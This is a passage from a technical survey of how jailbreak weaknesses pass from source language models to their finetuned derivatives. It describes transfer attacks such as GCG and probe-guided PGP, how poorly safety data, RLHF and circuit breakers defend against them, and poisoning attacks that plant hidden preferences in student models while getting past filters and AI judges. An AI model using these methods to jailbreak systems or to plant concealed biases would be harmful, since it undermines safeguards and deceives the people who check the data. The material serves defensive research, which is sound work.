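A weaker version of the argument holds for deep networks. The finetuning loss contains no term for the attack, so any effect on the weakness is accidental and can reduce it or make it worse. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that finetuning can make a model less safe. Only experiments can show how large these accidental effects are in practice and whether they tend to leave the same weaknesses in place each time.

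### Predicting transfer from the source model alone

If finetuning mostly leaves weaknesses alone, it should be possible to predict from the source model which prompts will still work on a derived model. Tan and colleagues tested this with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's hidden state and outputs yes or no depending on whether the sum exceeds a threshold. If a classifier this simple can predict something, the hidden state must contain that information in an accessible form.

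For each source model, they used GCG, an older search program, to look for jailbreak prompts for 400 harmful requests, and recorded the model's hidden states at every layer. They then ran the prompts on five models finetuned from that source and labelled a prompt as transferable to a finetuned model if it worked on both that model and the source. They trained the probes on the labels from four of the finetuned models and tested whether they could predict the labels for the fifth.

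For Llama-2-7b, the probes were right at least about 75% of the time from roughly the 15th of its 32 layers onwards, and less often in earlier layers. The pattern held even when the fifth model specialised in school mathematics and none of the other four did, and the other source models showed similar trends. Accuracy exceeded 80% in the first version of the study, but that test was easier and less useful because each probe learned from the same derived model whose labels it had to predict.

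The result suggests that much the same prompts keep working after different finetuning tasks, but the labels weaken this evidence. A prompt that already failed on the source model counts as untransferable, so a probe can score well by recognising which prompts work on the source model, without any information about what finetuning does.

By a rough calculation, a probe that detected only whether a prompt worked on the source model could beat the probes' 75% accuracy at predicting transfer. In the main experiment, 45% of GCG's prompts worked on Llama-2-7b, and 24.4% worked on both it and a derived model. If the 400 prompts behaved similarly, about 76 in every 100 were untransferable, and 55 of those failed on the source. A probe that perfectly detected success on the source would classify all the transferable prompts correctly, along with 55 of the 76 others. On a test set with equal numbers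 of both kinds, its accuracy would be 86%. On a set with the original proportions, a probe that labelled every prompt untransferable would score 76%. A better test would use only prompts that worked on the source and measure how well the probes predict which of them transfer.

Other results in the study support the idea more directly. The PGP attack uses the probes' weights as directions for pushing the source model's hidden states. When the researchers gave more weight to the directions for transfer, relative to the direction for success on the source, the TSR on one Llama-2-7b derivative rose steadily from 56% to 66%, though with 100 requests the rise could be partly due to chance. The finetuning tasks behind the directions made little difference. Against a derivative trained for programming, the attack reached 76% with directions from two general-purpose models and a mathematics model,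 and 72% when a programming model replaced one of the general-purpose ones. Prompts made on one derived model also transferred moderately well to other models finetuned from the same source.

### Similar models fail on similar prompts

A derived model and its source are an extreme case of two similar models. If similarity in general makes jailbreaks transfer, we would expect the derived model to inherit its source's vulnerability to them unless finetuning makes the two models very different.

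Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, examined 33 kinds of jailbreak on 20 open models. For each of the 380 ordered pairs of models, they measured how well prompts that worked on the first model worked on the second, and compared this with how similar the two models' internal representations were. They measured similarity using only harmless prompts, by checking which ones lie close together in each model's hidden states. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the two models have more of these neighbours in common.

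Prompts transferred more between models with similar representations, and more if they had worked strongly on the first model. These correlations could have other causes, though. For example, models with similar representations may also have had similar safety training.

Angell and colleagues therefore deliberately raised the similarity by distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. They used the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and never sent it a harmful request. They also mixed in 5,120 of the student's own refusals of harmful requests so that the student wouldn't lose its safety training. They tested three pairs of models from different families. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 when a Qwen2.5 model learned from a larger Gemma 2 model, and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. These increases are large, since the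 researchers rarely found a similarity above 0.5 between any two models.

Transfer rose in all three pairs, meaning that prompts that worked strongly on the student worked on the teacher more often than before. This held for both an existing collection of jailbreaks and new prompts optimised on the student. The teacher had not changed, so the increase must have come from the student, whose weaknesses now matched the teacher's more closely. A control experiment within the Llama 3 family, with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student, barely changed the similarity. The researchers attribute this to the two models already being about as similar as their sizes allow.

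The experiment also roughly indicates how far finetuning moves a model. Angell and colleagues trained each student for one pass with a learning rate of 0.00001, the same settings Tan and colleagues used for their derived models, and similarity changed by 0.10 to 0.14. A derived model starts as an exact copy of its source, with a similarity of 1. Neither study measured how far ordinary finetuning moves it from there, but if one pass moves it by a comparable amount, it will still resemble its source far more than any separately trained model does.

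Models' answers also provide evidence for the same link. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) sent the same prompts to 82 models from 24 providers and measured how similar their answers were. They then estimated how often jailbreaks would succeed on a model from the success rates for the five models that answered most like it. These estimates were more accurate than the average over all models, and usually more accurate than the average for the same provider. Harmless prompts produced about as accurate estimates as a typical category of harmful ones. But the method predicts only the overall jailbreak success rate for a model, and two models with the same rate may fail on different prompts.

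### Why some prompts survive and others do not

On average, between a tenth and a third of PGP's working prompts stopped working after finetuning, depending on the source model. For GCG's prompts on Llama-2-7b, the share was nearly half. A simple way to think about this is to let $s(x)$ be the strength of the source model's tendency to comply with prompt $x$ rather than refuse, so that the jailbreak works if $s(x)>0$. Finetuning changes the tendency by some amount $\delta(x)$. The prompt still works on the derived model if

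$$s(x)+\delta(x)>0$$

If finetuning makes a model slightly less vulnerable to a prompt, the prompt stops working if it barely worked on the source model, but still works if it had a wide margin. This agrees with Angell and colleagues' finding that strong jailbreaks transfer better.

Research on nonsense strings that attackers append to a request supports the same conclusion. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) examines the refusal direction, the direction in a model's hidden states associated with refusing. A string was more likely to transfer the further it pushed the hidden state away from this direction. Transfer also depended on how strongly the request activated the refusal direction without the string, and on how far the string moved the hidden state in other directions. Similarity in meaning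 between two requests only weakly predicted whether a string would transfer.

Whether a jailbreak transfers also depends on its style. Angell and colleagues found that prompts asking a model to play a character transferred far more often than prompts that hide the request in a cipher. They suggest that role-play exploits representations that many models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of individual models. A derived model has most of its source's quirks too, so it is less protected against attacks that exploit them. This fits the own-source gap of nearly 60 points that Tan and colleagues found with closely fitted strings in the first version of their study. Shared representations can explain the weaknesses common to many models, but the own-source gap comes from what a derived model shares only with its source.

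### Prediction is not the same as cause

The experiments don't fully support the conclusion that certain features of the source model's hidden states cause jailbreaks to transfer and that a defence should change those features.

Tan and colleagues compared four types of probe on the last layer of Llama-2-7b. For each type, they measured how accurately the probe classified prompts and how well the attack worked against the derivative finetuned on Alpaca when guided by that probe.

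| Probe | Type | Accuracy (%) | TSR when it guided the attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Linear | 75.3 | 44 |
| Support vector machine | Linear | 77.4 | 69 |
| Support vector machine, RBF kernel | Non-linear | 80.5 | 2 |
| Support vector machine, Nyström method | Non-linear | 82.7 | 3 |

The two most accurate probes were useless for guiding the attack. Even the two linear probes, which had almost the same accuracy, differed by 25 points in TSR. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor indicator of whether the pattern it detects affects transfer.

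Tan and colleagues suspect that the non-linear probes distort the geometry of the hidden states. A simpler possibility is that a linear probe has the same direction from "won't transfer" to "will transfer" for every prompt, while a non-linear probe's boundary bends, so a direction that works for one prompt may not work for another. The comparison used only one derived model and one way of turning probes into attacks, so it doesn't show that linear probes are generally better for this purpose.

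Some simple directions in a model's hidden states do affect its behavior. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) extracted a direction from the hidden states for one type of jailbreak and used it to make other, quite different types less effective. Because this experiment changed the hidden states and observed the result, it is better evidence of cause than a probe's accuracy. Effective jailbreaks also noticeably weakened the model's internal signal that a request was harmful. If many jailbreaks depend on the same mechanism, and finetuning leaves it unchanged, a derived model would inherit the weakness to all of them.

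The distillation experiment is also an intervention, but it changed more than the representations. The student learned to answer like the teacher, so the increase in transfer could come from similar behaviour, with the similar hidden states as a by-product. The timing doesn't settle this, because similarity rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, while transfer followed a different curve. Angell and colleagues think this mismatch may be because they measured similarity at only one layer. They wrote in an earlier version of their abstract that raising similarity "causally increases transfer", but changed "causally" to "systematically" in the ICLR 2026 version.

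Similar representations may also not be necessary for attacks to transfer. Two networks can represent inputs differently and still give the same output for every input, in which case any text prompt that jailbreaks one also jailbreaks the other. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* builds on this distinction and argues that attacks on inputs both models read in the same way, such as text, transfer readily, while attacks on hidden states transfer only if the models' internal geometries match.

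The dispute matters little for inheritance itself, because a derived model normally uses its source's vocabulary and has similar representations and behaviour. It matters more for defences, because rearranging a model's internals without changing its outputs can stop a text attack only if later training makes the outputs differ.

### Early layers do not stay fixed

Researchers studying image classifiers explained inheritance more specifically by finding that the early layers, which detect simple features such as edges and textures, change little during finetuning. They then designed attacks aimed at those layers. If language models worked the same way, a defender might concentrate on retraining a few early layers.

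Tan and colleagues checked this by measuring how much each layer of Llama-2-7b changed during finetuning on each of their five tasks. They found no layers that clearly stayed fixed. They also adapted one of the image attacks, L4A, to language models by aiming it at the middle layers that had changed least. Its TSR on the Llama-2-7b derivatives was 1.8%, compared with 24.4% for GCG without this addition. On the derivatives of the other seven sources, L4A's average TSR was between 2.8% and 11.0%.

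The failure of L4A is weak evidence about the layers themselves, because the method was designed for images, where an attacker can change every pixel by a tiny amount, which isn't possible with text tokens. The direct measurement is better evidence, but it covers only one source model, and the size of a change in the weights is a poor predictor of its effect on the model's behaviour. Still, a provider has no good reason to assume that the inherited weaknesses lie in a few early layers. If anything, the probes suggest that the relevant information is in the middle and later layers.

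### The dilemma of selective forgetting

Finetuning with more data or larger steps might remove inherited weaknesses, but it could also remove what the provider wanted from the source model, because the same resistance to change preserves both. Training from random weights would avoid inheritance altogether, but the provider would lose the grammar, general knowledge and safety training that made the source model worth using.

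In the two-weight example, suppose the second weight also serves a useful skill, and the correct output for the input (0, 1) is 3. Setting the weight to 0 stops the attack and destroys the skill. More generally, suppose an attack $a$ is a combination of inputs $x_i$ whose outputs must stay the same, so that $a=\sum_i c_i x_i$. Then the model's response to the attack is

$$w\cdot a=\sum_i c_i\,(w\cdot x_i)$$

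Every term on the right has to keep its value, so the response to the attack can't change either. Finetuning can selectively remove a weakness from a linear model only if the attack has some feature that the useful inputs lack.

If there is such a feature, the attack becomes (0, 1, 1) and the useful input becomes (0, 1, 0). The weights (0, 3, −3) solve the problem, because they give an output of 0 for the attack and 3 for the useful input. But gradient descent will not find these weights from finetuning data in which the third number is always 0. The data must include examples that contain the attack's distinguishing feature along with the correct output, and a provider's insurance claims or mathematics problems don't include any. Deep networks can separate inputs in more complicated ways than a linear model can, but training them still requires some information about which behavior to remove.

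The derived models in the main experiment kept both their sources' refusals of plainly worded harmful requests and most of their weakness to PGP's prompts. Protection can also transfer between separate models. Helm and colleagues optimised defences that add text to a model's input, and found that a defence chosen for one model tended to work better on models that answered similarly. Picking the defence from the most similar model reduced successful attacks by 4.1% more than picking it from a model by the same provider.

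A provider that finetunes more aggressively cannot control which inherited properties the model loses first, and the refusals may well disappear before the weaknesses do.

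## Adding safety examples and alignment training

Finetuning data such as insurance claims or mathematics problems does not show which behaviour training should remove, so most teams begin by mixing in refusals of harmful requests or giving the model another round of safety training. These methods give little protection against inherited jailbreaks. Tan and colleagues tried four of them on models derived from eight source models, and between 47% and 76% of the attacks still worked.

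### How the methods work

The simplest method is to add safety data, meaning harmful requests paired with refusals, to the finetuning set. The loss then has two parts:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{task}}}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\;-\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{safe}}}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The second sum is low when the model gives a high probability to the refusals. Tan and colleagues added 1,000 pairs from a public collection by Federico Bianchi and colleagues (2024) to each of their five task data sets. These data sets differ in size, so the safety data made up about 1% of the examples for CodeAlpaca, 5% for Alpaca and 11% for GSM8K.

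Intent labels are meant to help models recognise disguised requests. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, trained models to state what a request is really asking for before responding. They used adversarial instructions as training examples, so the models were trained on disguised requests as well as plain ones. In their own tests, no attack succeeded more than 50% of the time. Tan and colleagues generated 1,000 examples by the same procedure and added them to the finetuning data.

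Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a second model, the reward model, which has learned from people's choices between answers to predict how much they would like a new one. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim p_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{start}}\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that change. Tan and colleagues applied RLHF to the models they had finetuned on Alpaca, using a ready-made reward model and $\beta=0.02$.

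Circuit breakers work on the hidden states instead of the answers. The method comes from Andy Zou and colleagues (2024), who use one set of texts with harmful content and another of ordinary texts. In simplified form, the loss is

$$L=c_s\max\big(0,\cos(h_0(x_s),h(x_s))\big)+c_r\,\lVert h_0(x_r)-h(x_r)\rVert$$

where $h_0$ is the hidden state before training, $h$ the hidden state now, $x_s$ a harmful text and $x_r$ an ordinary one. The first term pushes the model's state on harmful text away from its original direction, and falls to zero once the two are at right angles. The second keeps the states on ordinary text where they were. If training succeeds, a model that starts to produce harmful content ends up in a state from which it can't continue sensibly, whichever prompt brought it there. Tan and colleagues trained their circuit breakers with LoRA on the original data.

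### Results against inherited jailbreaks

The table shows the TSR, in per cent, of PGP, the main attack in the revised study. The first four columns of numbers are averages over the five models derived from each source. The last two cover only the model finetuned on Alpaca, because Tan and colleagues tested RLHF only on that task.

| Source model | No defence | Safety data | Intent labels | Circuit breakers | Alpaca, no defence | Alpaca, RLHF |
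|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 69.6 | 66.6 | 58.8 | 54.6 | 69 | 62 |
| Llama-2-13b | 62.6 | 58.4 | 51.2 | 48.0 | 62 | 54 |
| Llama-3-8b | 75.8 | 68.0 | 60.6 | 61.6 | 77 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-7b | 89.0 | 75.4 | 71.8 | 66.8 | 83 | 70 |
| Qwen-7b | 71.0 | 58.2 | 53.8 | 60.4 | 76 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-7b | 86.2 | 66.0 | 61.4 | 58.8 | 81 | 76 |
| Gemma-7b | 67.2 | 51.6 | 47.4 | 52.0 | 71 | 60 |
| Baichuan2-7b | 85.6 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 66.2 | 82 | 74 |

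Safety data lowered TSR by an average of 11 points across the source models, intent labels by 16, and circuit breakers by 17. RLHF lowered it by 8 points on the one task where it was tested.

Some of these falls are too small to distinguish from chance. Based on the earlier estimates of sampling error, the threshold for a five-model average is between 6 and 13 points, depending on how strongly the five results are correlated.

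With safety data, the fall exceeds the stricter threshold of 13 points only for DeepSeek-7b, Gemma-7b and Qwen2.5-7b. The two Llama 2 models have falls of 3 and 4 points, which are below even the lower threshold. With intent labels, the fall exceeds 13 points for every source model except the two Llama 2 models, where the falls of about 11 points are uncertain. With circuit breakers, the fall exceeds 13 points for every source model except Qwen-7b.

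Each RLHF result comes from 100 prompts and a single derived model, and only DeepSeek-7b's 13-point fall is clearly larger than sampling error. However, TSR fell for all eight source models. If RLHF had no effect, the chance of all eight results moving in the same direction would be about 1 in 128, so RLHF probably helps slightly. The same reasoning applies to safety data.

The improvement from circuit breakers makes little difference against a persistent attacker. If an attacker tries three different prompts for the same request against a Llama-2-7b derivative, and each prompt succeeds or fails independently, at least one works 97% of the time without a defence and 91% of the time with circuit breakers. Real prompts for one request tend to fail together, so both numbers are too high, but extra attempts still undo much of the defence's benefit.

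In the first version of the study, Tan and colleagues used up to 2,000 safety examples, which lowered TSR from nearly 60% to 42% at best. That drop is larger than any from 1,000 examples in the revision, except for Qwen2.5-7b's. But the first version also used a different attack, whose odd strings are more closely fitted to one model, so the comparison doesn't show that the extra examples caused the larger drop.

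Defences that don't change the model's weights helped even less. A perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, stopped none of PGP's prompts, which read as normal language. Adding a safety reminder or a few sample refusals to every prompt lowered TSR by 2 to 8 points for seven source models and by about 20 for Qwen2.5-7b. The sample refusals lowered TSR for Qwen2.5-7b's derivatives to 65.4%, about the same as finetuning on 1,000 safety examples did. Much of that model's apparent gain from safety data may therefore come from a stronger tendency to refuse, which a reminder can also produce, rather than from repairing the weakness.

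Intent labels also performed worse here than in their developers' tests. Average TSR stayed above 50% for seven of the eight source models. This could be because PGP is a strong attack, or because Tan and colleagues mixed the intent examples into a much larger set of unrelated tasks.

All these results come from prompts made on the original source model by an attack that doesn't account for the defence, so they don't measure how well an adaptive attacker would do. It is also unclear whether the methods reduced the inherited part of the weakness or the part that many models share. Testing this would require a comparison with prompts made on unrelated models.

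### Refusals cover the wrong inputs

These results are modest mainly because the safety data consist of requests the model already refuses, so training on them has little to correct. The two Llama 2 source models, for example, complied with none of the plain requests in Tan and colleagues' tests.

The size of the correction follows from the loss. For a single token, the gradient of $-\log p$ with respect to the model's score for the correct token has size

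$$\left|\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z}\right|=1-p$$

where $z$ is the score and $p$ the resulting probability. If the model already gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.99, the gradient is 0.01. On a jailbreak prompt where that probability is only 0.2, the gradient would be 0.8, or 80 times as large. The finetuning set contains the first kind of input and not the second, so training mostly adjusts how the model words its refusals. In the two-weight model described earlier, adding safety data of this kind is like adding more examples in which the second number is 0.

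The argument applies to some jailbreaks more than others, because they get past safety training in different ways. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) uses an established division into two types. "Mismatched generalization" attacks use a kind of input, such as text in an unusual encoding, that the model learned to understand in pretraining but that safety training hardly covered. Training on refusals of plain English requests can't be expected to help much against these attacks. Attacks with "competing objectives" use prompts that set the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse.

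Many of PGP's prompts are role-play, which is closer to the second type. Adding refusals to the safety data can make the model refuse such prompts even if the data contains no role-play, because all inputs pass through the same layers. A general increase in the tendency to refuse would stop only the prompts that barely worked before. This would explain why safety data helped only a little, though Tan and colleagues did not compare weak and strong prompts.

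With the same number of examples, intent labels gave a lower TSR than safety data for all eight source models, by 2 to 8 points. This also fits the argument, because the intent-label examples include disguised requests and so cover more of the inputs that matter. But they also train the model to analyse a request before answering, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

RLHF has a similar gap in coverage. Its objective averages the reward over the training prompts $x$, so answers to jailbreak prompts affect the result only if the training set includes such prompts. All eight source models went through reinforcement learning before their release. PGP's prompts are by definition jailbreaks that still work after this training, and another round with training prompts like the earlier ones would probably miss many of them again.

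Circuit breakers should depend less on the wording of the prompt, because they act on the hidden states in which a model produces harmful content. They were the most effective of the four methods for five of the eight source models. But the training changes the hidden states that the harmful training texts produce, and a jailbreak may lead to harmful content through different states, for example when the model speaks as a character in a play.

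Filtering the finetuning data doesn't help at all, because an inherited weakness is already in the weights when finetuning begins.

### Biases that survive clean data

*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) tested whether finetuning image classifiers on clean data removes the source model's flaws. To plant a flaw, the researchers added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They trained source models on the altered collection and finetuned them on other data sets that contained no yellow squares. Then they added the square to test images that the finetuned models had classified correctly, and counted how often the models now got them wrong.

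The square caused more errors in these models than in models with a clean source. The effect was strongest when the researchers retrained only the last layer, but it persisted when they retrained all the layers. Adding the square to more of the source images made the source model more sensitive to it, but did not clearly change how much of that sensitivity remained after finetuning.

Flaws that nobody had planted also survived finetuning. In one experiment, the source model learned to recognise dogs from pictures in which dogs, but not cats, always appeared with people. After finetuning on pictures of cats and dogs without people, the model was still more likely to answer "dog" when a person was present. In another experiment, models finetuned from ordinary ImageNet classifiers responded to round yellow shapes, which are associated with tennis balls in ImageNet, although the new data set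 had no tennis balls. Models trained from scratch on the same data did not respond to these shapes.

Salman and colleagues also tried to correct the planted flaw by adding the yellow square at random to images of every class in the new data. This worked when they trained all the layers, but part of the flaw remained when they retrained only the last layer. Data that contain a misleading feature together with the right answers are therefore much better at correcting such a flaw than data that merely lack the feature.

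In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion. They started from a model trained to tell men from women and finetuned it to recognise 11 other attributes of faces, with 1,024 images for each. To measure bias, they compared how often the model wrongly reported an attribute for women and for men. The finetuned model was no more biased than those built from less gendered source models for seven attributes, but was more biased for the other four.

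The choice of source model mattered less with more finetuning data. It stopped mattering at around 512 images for earrings and around 4,096 for bags under the eyes. Changing the mix of men and women in the finetuning data also reduced bias. In one case, raising the correlation between gender and the attribute from 20% to 30% cut the bias nearly in half with no loss of performance.

Wang and Russakovsky trained every layer, and they think Salman and colleagues probably got a different result because they froze layers. Frozen layers can explain why correction failed when only the last layer changed, but not why the yellow squares and the people next to dogs still had an effect after full finetuning. A better explanation for those effects is that the finetuning data contained no squares or people, whereas Wang and Russakovsky's data always contained both men and women.

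*Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) describes several studies in which the social bias of a pretrained language model did not correlate with the bias of models finetuned from it. The paper itself found a strong correlation when developers adapt a model with prompts and leave the weights unchanged. *Bias after Prompting* (2025), from researchers at Apple, extended this result, finding correlations of at least 0.94 for gender in one task and at least 0.98 for age in another. None of the prompts designed to reduce bias worked consistently across models, tasks and groups, much as safety reminders did little against PGP for most source models.

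Social bias may be easier to overwrite than vulnerability to jailbreaks because many ordinary finetuning sets mention men and women, old and young people, while hardly any contain jailbreak prompts. The experiments on images offer some hope, since they show that finetuning can remove an inherited flaw if all the weights can change and the data contain the right feature. But the researchers knew they were looking for a yellow square, whereas a provider doesn't know which prompts an attacker will find.

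### Models trained on another model's answers

A model can also acquire flaws from another model without starting from its weights. This can happen in distillation, where developers train a student model on a teacher's answers. The Alpaca dataset, for example, consists of answers from an OpenAI model. Checking the data seems more promising here, because the student learns from the teacher only through the data. However, two studies from 2026 show that these checks can still fail.

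Both build on subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. They gave a teacher model a preference for a certain animal and had it write number sequences. Student models trained on those sequences came to prefer the same animal. The effect largely vanished when the student came from a different model family than the teacher, which suggested that the two needed to share starting weights.

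In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used ordinary text to transfer a teacher model's preference to models from other families. They instructed the teacher to favour a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, while it wrote short answers to the Alpaca prompts. They then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 telltale patterns or that an AI judge rated as even slightly favourable to the target. The remaining answers looked harmless, such as "59°" for a temperature conversion.

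Four different student models nevertheless developed the preference. Each student answered 50 variations of a question about its favourite thing of the relevant kind. The table shows the percentage of answers that named the target for GPT-4.1 trained on answers by Gemma-3. Students trained on clean answers stayed near zero.

| Target | 10% of answers removed at random | Filtered by a judge that knew the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
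|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64 | 66 | 44 |
| Ronald Reagan | 80 | 64 | 60 |
| Stalin | 33 | 22 | 8 |
| United Kingdom | 50 | 56 | 44 |

Each result came from only 50 questions, so differences of less than about 20 points could be due to chance. The judge therefore made no clear difference, even though the researchers had told it the target and how the attack worked. Paraphrasing weakened the effect but usually left a strong preference.

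None of the 11 defences that Draganov and colleagues tried on the data reliably stopped the attack. The word-frequency and AI-judge filters flagged less than 6% of the poisoned answers, about as many as in clean data. But similar filters had caught all or nearly all of the examples in several older attacks. A classifier trained on real poisoned answers stopped the attack when the target was Stalin but failed for the other three targets.

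The effect's strength depended on the share of poisoned answers, not their number. It was about as strong with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000, so mixing in answers from other sources should dilute it. Questioning the finished model helped more than checking the data. In the tests on Reagan, direct questions raised suspicion in every evaluation of the poisoned model, compared with 30% of evaluations of a clean one, but they were much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

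Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, examined what teacher and student need to have in common. They again used number sequences, with small models whose training histories they could compare. They counted the training runs in which a student preferred the target animal more than every control student did, and measured how much the preference rose in those runs.

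| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first three rows cover Pythia models, and the last covers pairs of one Pythia and one OLMo model. The effect doesn't require a shared origin, but it was far stronger with one. A provider who finetunes a public model on answers from another model with the same source would be the most exposed. In a second kind of training, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. There the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and using the same model for teacher and student didn't consistently strengthen the effect.

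The study also helps explain why filters miss the signal, which can lie in how often the teacher uses each number and not in any single example. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers, preserving only how often the teacher had used each number first. In three Pythia models, these random sequences still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference. In OLMo models they passed on only 5% to 36%, so the order or context of the numbers must matter more in those models.

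These experiments concern preferences, mostly for animals or public figures, not jailbreaks. Tang and colleagues mostly used models with 160 million parameters, and some of their strongest results came after training so long that it damaged the student's language ability. The best evidence that jailbreak weaknesses can spread this way is Angell and colleagues' distillation experiment, in which students trained on a teacher's harmless answers became more vulnerable to the prompts that jailbreak the teacher.

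A finetuned model can inherit a flaw through its source model's weights or learn it from a teacher model's answers, and the two cases need different remedies. Clean finetuning data do not remove a flaw that is already in the weights, whereas a different data set would have avoided one learned from the answers. A provider who suspects either can train two more models, one from the same source on other data and one from an unrelated source on the same data. The flaw came from the weights if it appears only in the first model, and from the teacher's answers if it appears only in the second.

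### Would more safety training work?

Tan and colleagues' results show that small amounts of safety training do little, but they leave open what large amounts would do. In the revised study, each model was trained once on 1,000 safety examples, or about 63 batches of 16, compared with 1,250 batches for the Alpaca data. Companies that train chat models use far more safety examples, including attacks people found by trying to break earlier versions. Small amounts of data can be effective for some purposes, since Xiangyu Qi and colleagues weakened a model's safety training with ten examples. But teaching a model to resist many kinds of attack may take more data than making it refuse less often.

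Tan and colleagues also tested the defences on models that are small and old by current standards. The models have 7 to 13 billion parameters, and the newest, Qwen2.5-7b, came out in September 2024. After training on a few refusals, larger or newer models might generalise better to disguised requests. Without the defences, however, even the larger models remained vulnerable. TSR averaged 78% for a model with 1.1 billion parameters, 62% for one with 3 billion, and over 50% for both models with 70 billion, although these models differ in much besides size.

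Results on the largest commercial models suggest that even extensive safety training leaves gaps. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 working jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards. Of these, 19 hide the request in a cipher, the kind of input that safety training should miss according to the coverage argument. These results don't settle whether safety training prevents inherited weaknesses, because a finetuned model could remain open to new attacks and still resist those prepared on its source.

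Published comparisons of defences don't settle the question either. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, criticises existing benchmarks for relying on a single measure and covering too few kinds of attack, defence and judge. To find out whether safety training can prevent inheritance, researchers would have to finetune a current model on tens of thousands of varied attacks and correct responses, then run the full inheritance test described earlier. No one has published such a test. Providers still have good reason to include safety data, because they help preserve the refusals that finetuning can erode.

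## Training against attacks made on the source model

Safety data contains few of the inputs that jailbreak a model. Salman and colleagues' experiments with yellow squares suggest that finetuning works better when the data includes the attack paired with the correct answer. A provider can't know which attacks will come, but it has access to the same source model as the attacker, so it can create attacks on that model and train the derived model to respond to them correctly.

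Researchers have used versions of this idea on image classifiers for years. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) proposed training on adversarial examples made on fixed, pretrained models, in the hope that the classifier would also resist attacks from other models. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) is a defence against attackers who have only public models. Under the strongest transferred attack, it classified 62% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 36% for the best model with conventional adversarial training. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) adapted adversarial finetuning to public image models, using a small learning rate to preserve what they had already learned.

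In October 2026, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, applied the idea to weaknesses that speech recognition models inherit from their source.

### Inherited weaknesses in speech recognition

Companies often finetune a public model such as OpenAI's Whisper to transcribe a particular language better. Nafez and colleagues consider an attacker who adds faint noise to a recording to make the company's model transcribe it wrongly. The attacker computes the noise on the public model, without querying the company's model.

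The usual measure of transcription errors is the word error rate:

$$\mathrm{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of wrong words, $D$ the number of missing words, $I$ the number of extra words and $N$ the number of words in the correct transcript. Wrong and missing words together can't exceed $N$, so the rate passes 100% only if the model adds words. One model transcribed the three Polish words "zbiory byty obfite" as the five fragments "z biory ble o bfte". This is three wrong words and two extra ones, a rate of 5/3, or 167%.

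Whisper fails differently because it writes one token at a time and bases each on the ones before it. An attacked recording can make it repeat itself endlessly or write fluent but unrelated text. For example, Whisper transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a subtitle credit and a thank-you for watching. An error like this is particularly dangerous because a reader has no sign from the transcript that anything went wrong.

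Nafez and colleagues used four source models: Whisper-Medium, Whisper-Large-v3-Turbo, Wav2Vec2-Large-XLSR and MMS-1B. They finetuned each separately on about 30 hours of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, and tested on about 4 hours of speech per language. The noise had at most about 1/500 of the speech's energy, so a listener might notice a faint hiss in the pauses but would still understand every word.

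With ordinary finetuning, the average error rate was 16.4% on clean speech and 92.6% under attack. Finetuning two of the models on 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech instead of 30 lowered their error rate under attack by only 4 to 5 points, to about 82%. This is expected from the earlier argument, since clean recordings contain nothing that conflicts with the weakness.

The study didn't include a control using noise generated on an unrelated speech model, so it doesn't show how much of the weakness is specific to the source model.

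### One direction or all of them

At each training step, ordinary adversarial finetuning generates attacks against the current model and trains it to give the correct outputs on the attacked inputs. TransferBreaker's main component, base adversarial finetuning (Base-AFT), generates the attacks against the frozen source model instead. A first-order expansion shows why this could make a large difference.

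Let $L_b$ be the source model's loss on a recording $x$, $L_t$ the derived model's loss, and $\delta$ the noise, with a length of at most $\epsilon$. If the noise is small, then

$$L_t(x+\delta)\approx L_t(x)+\nabla L_t(x)\cdot\delta$$

The gradient $\nabla L_t(x)$ shows how strongly the loss reacts to a change in each part of the input. In ordinary adversarial finetuning, the worst noise points along this gradient, so training minimises approximately

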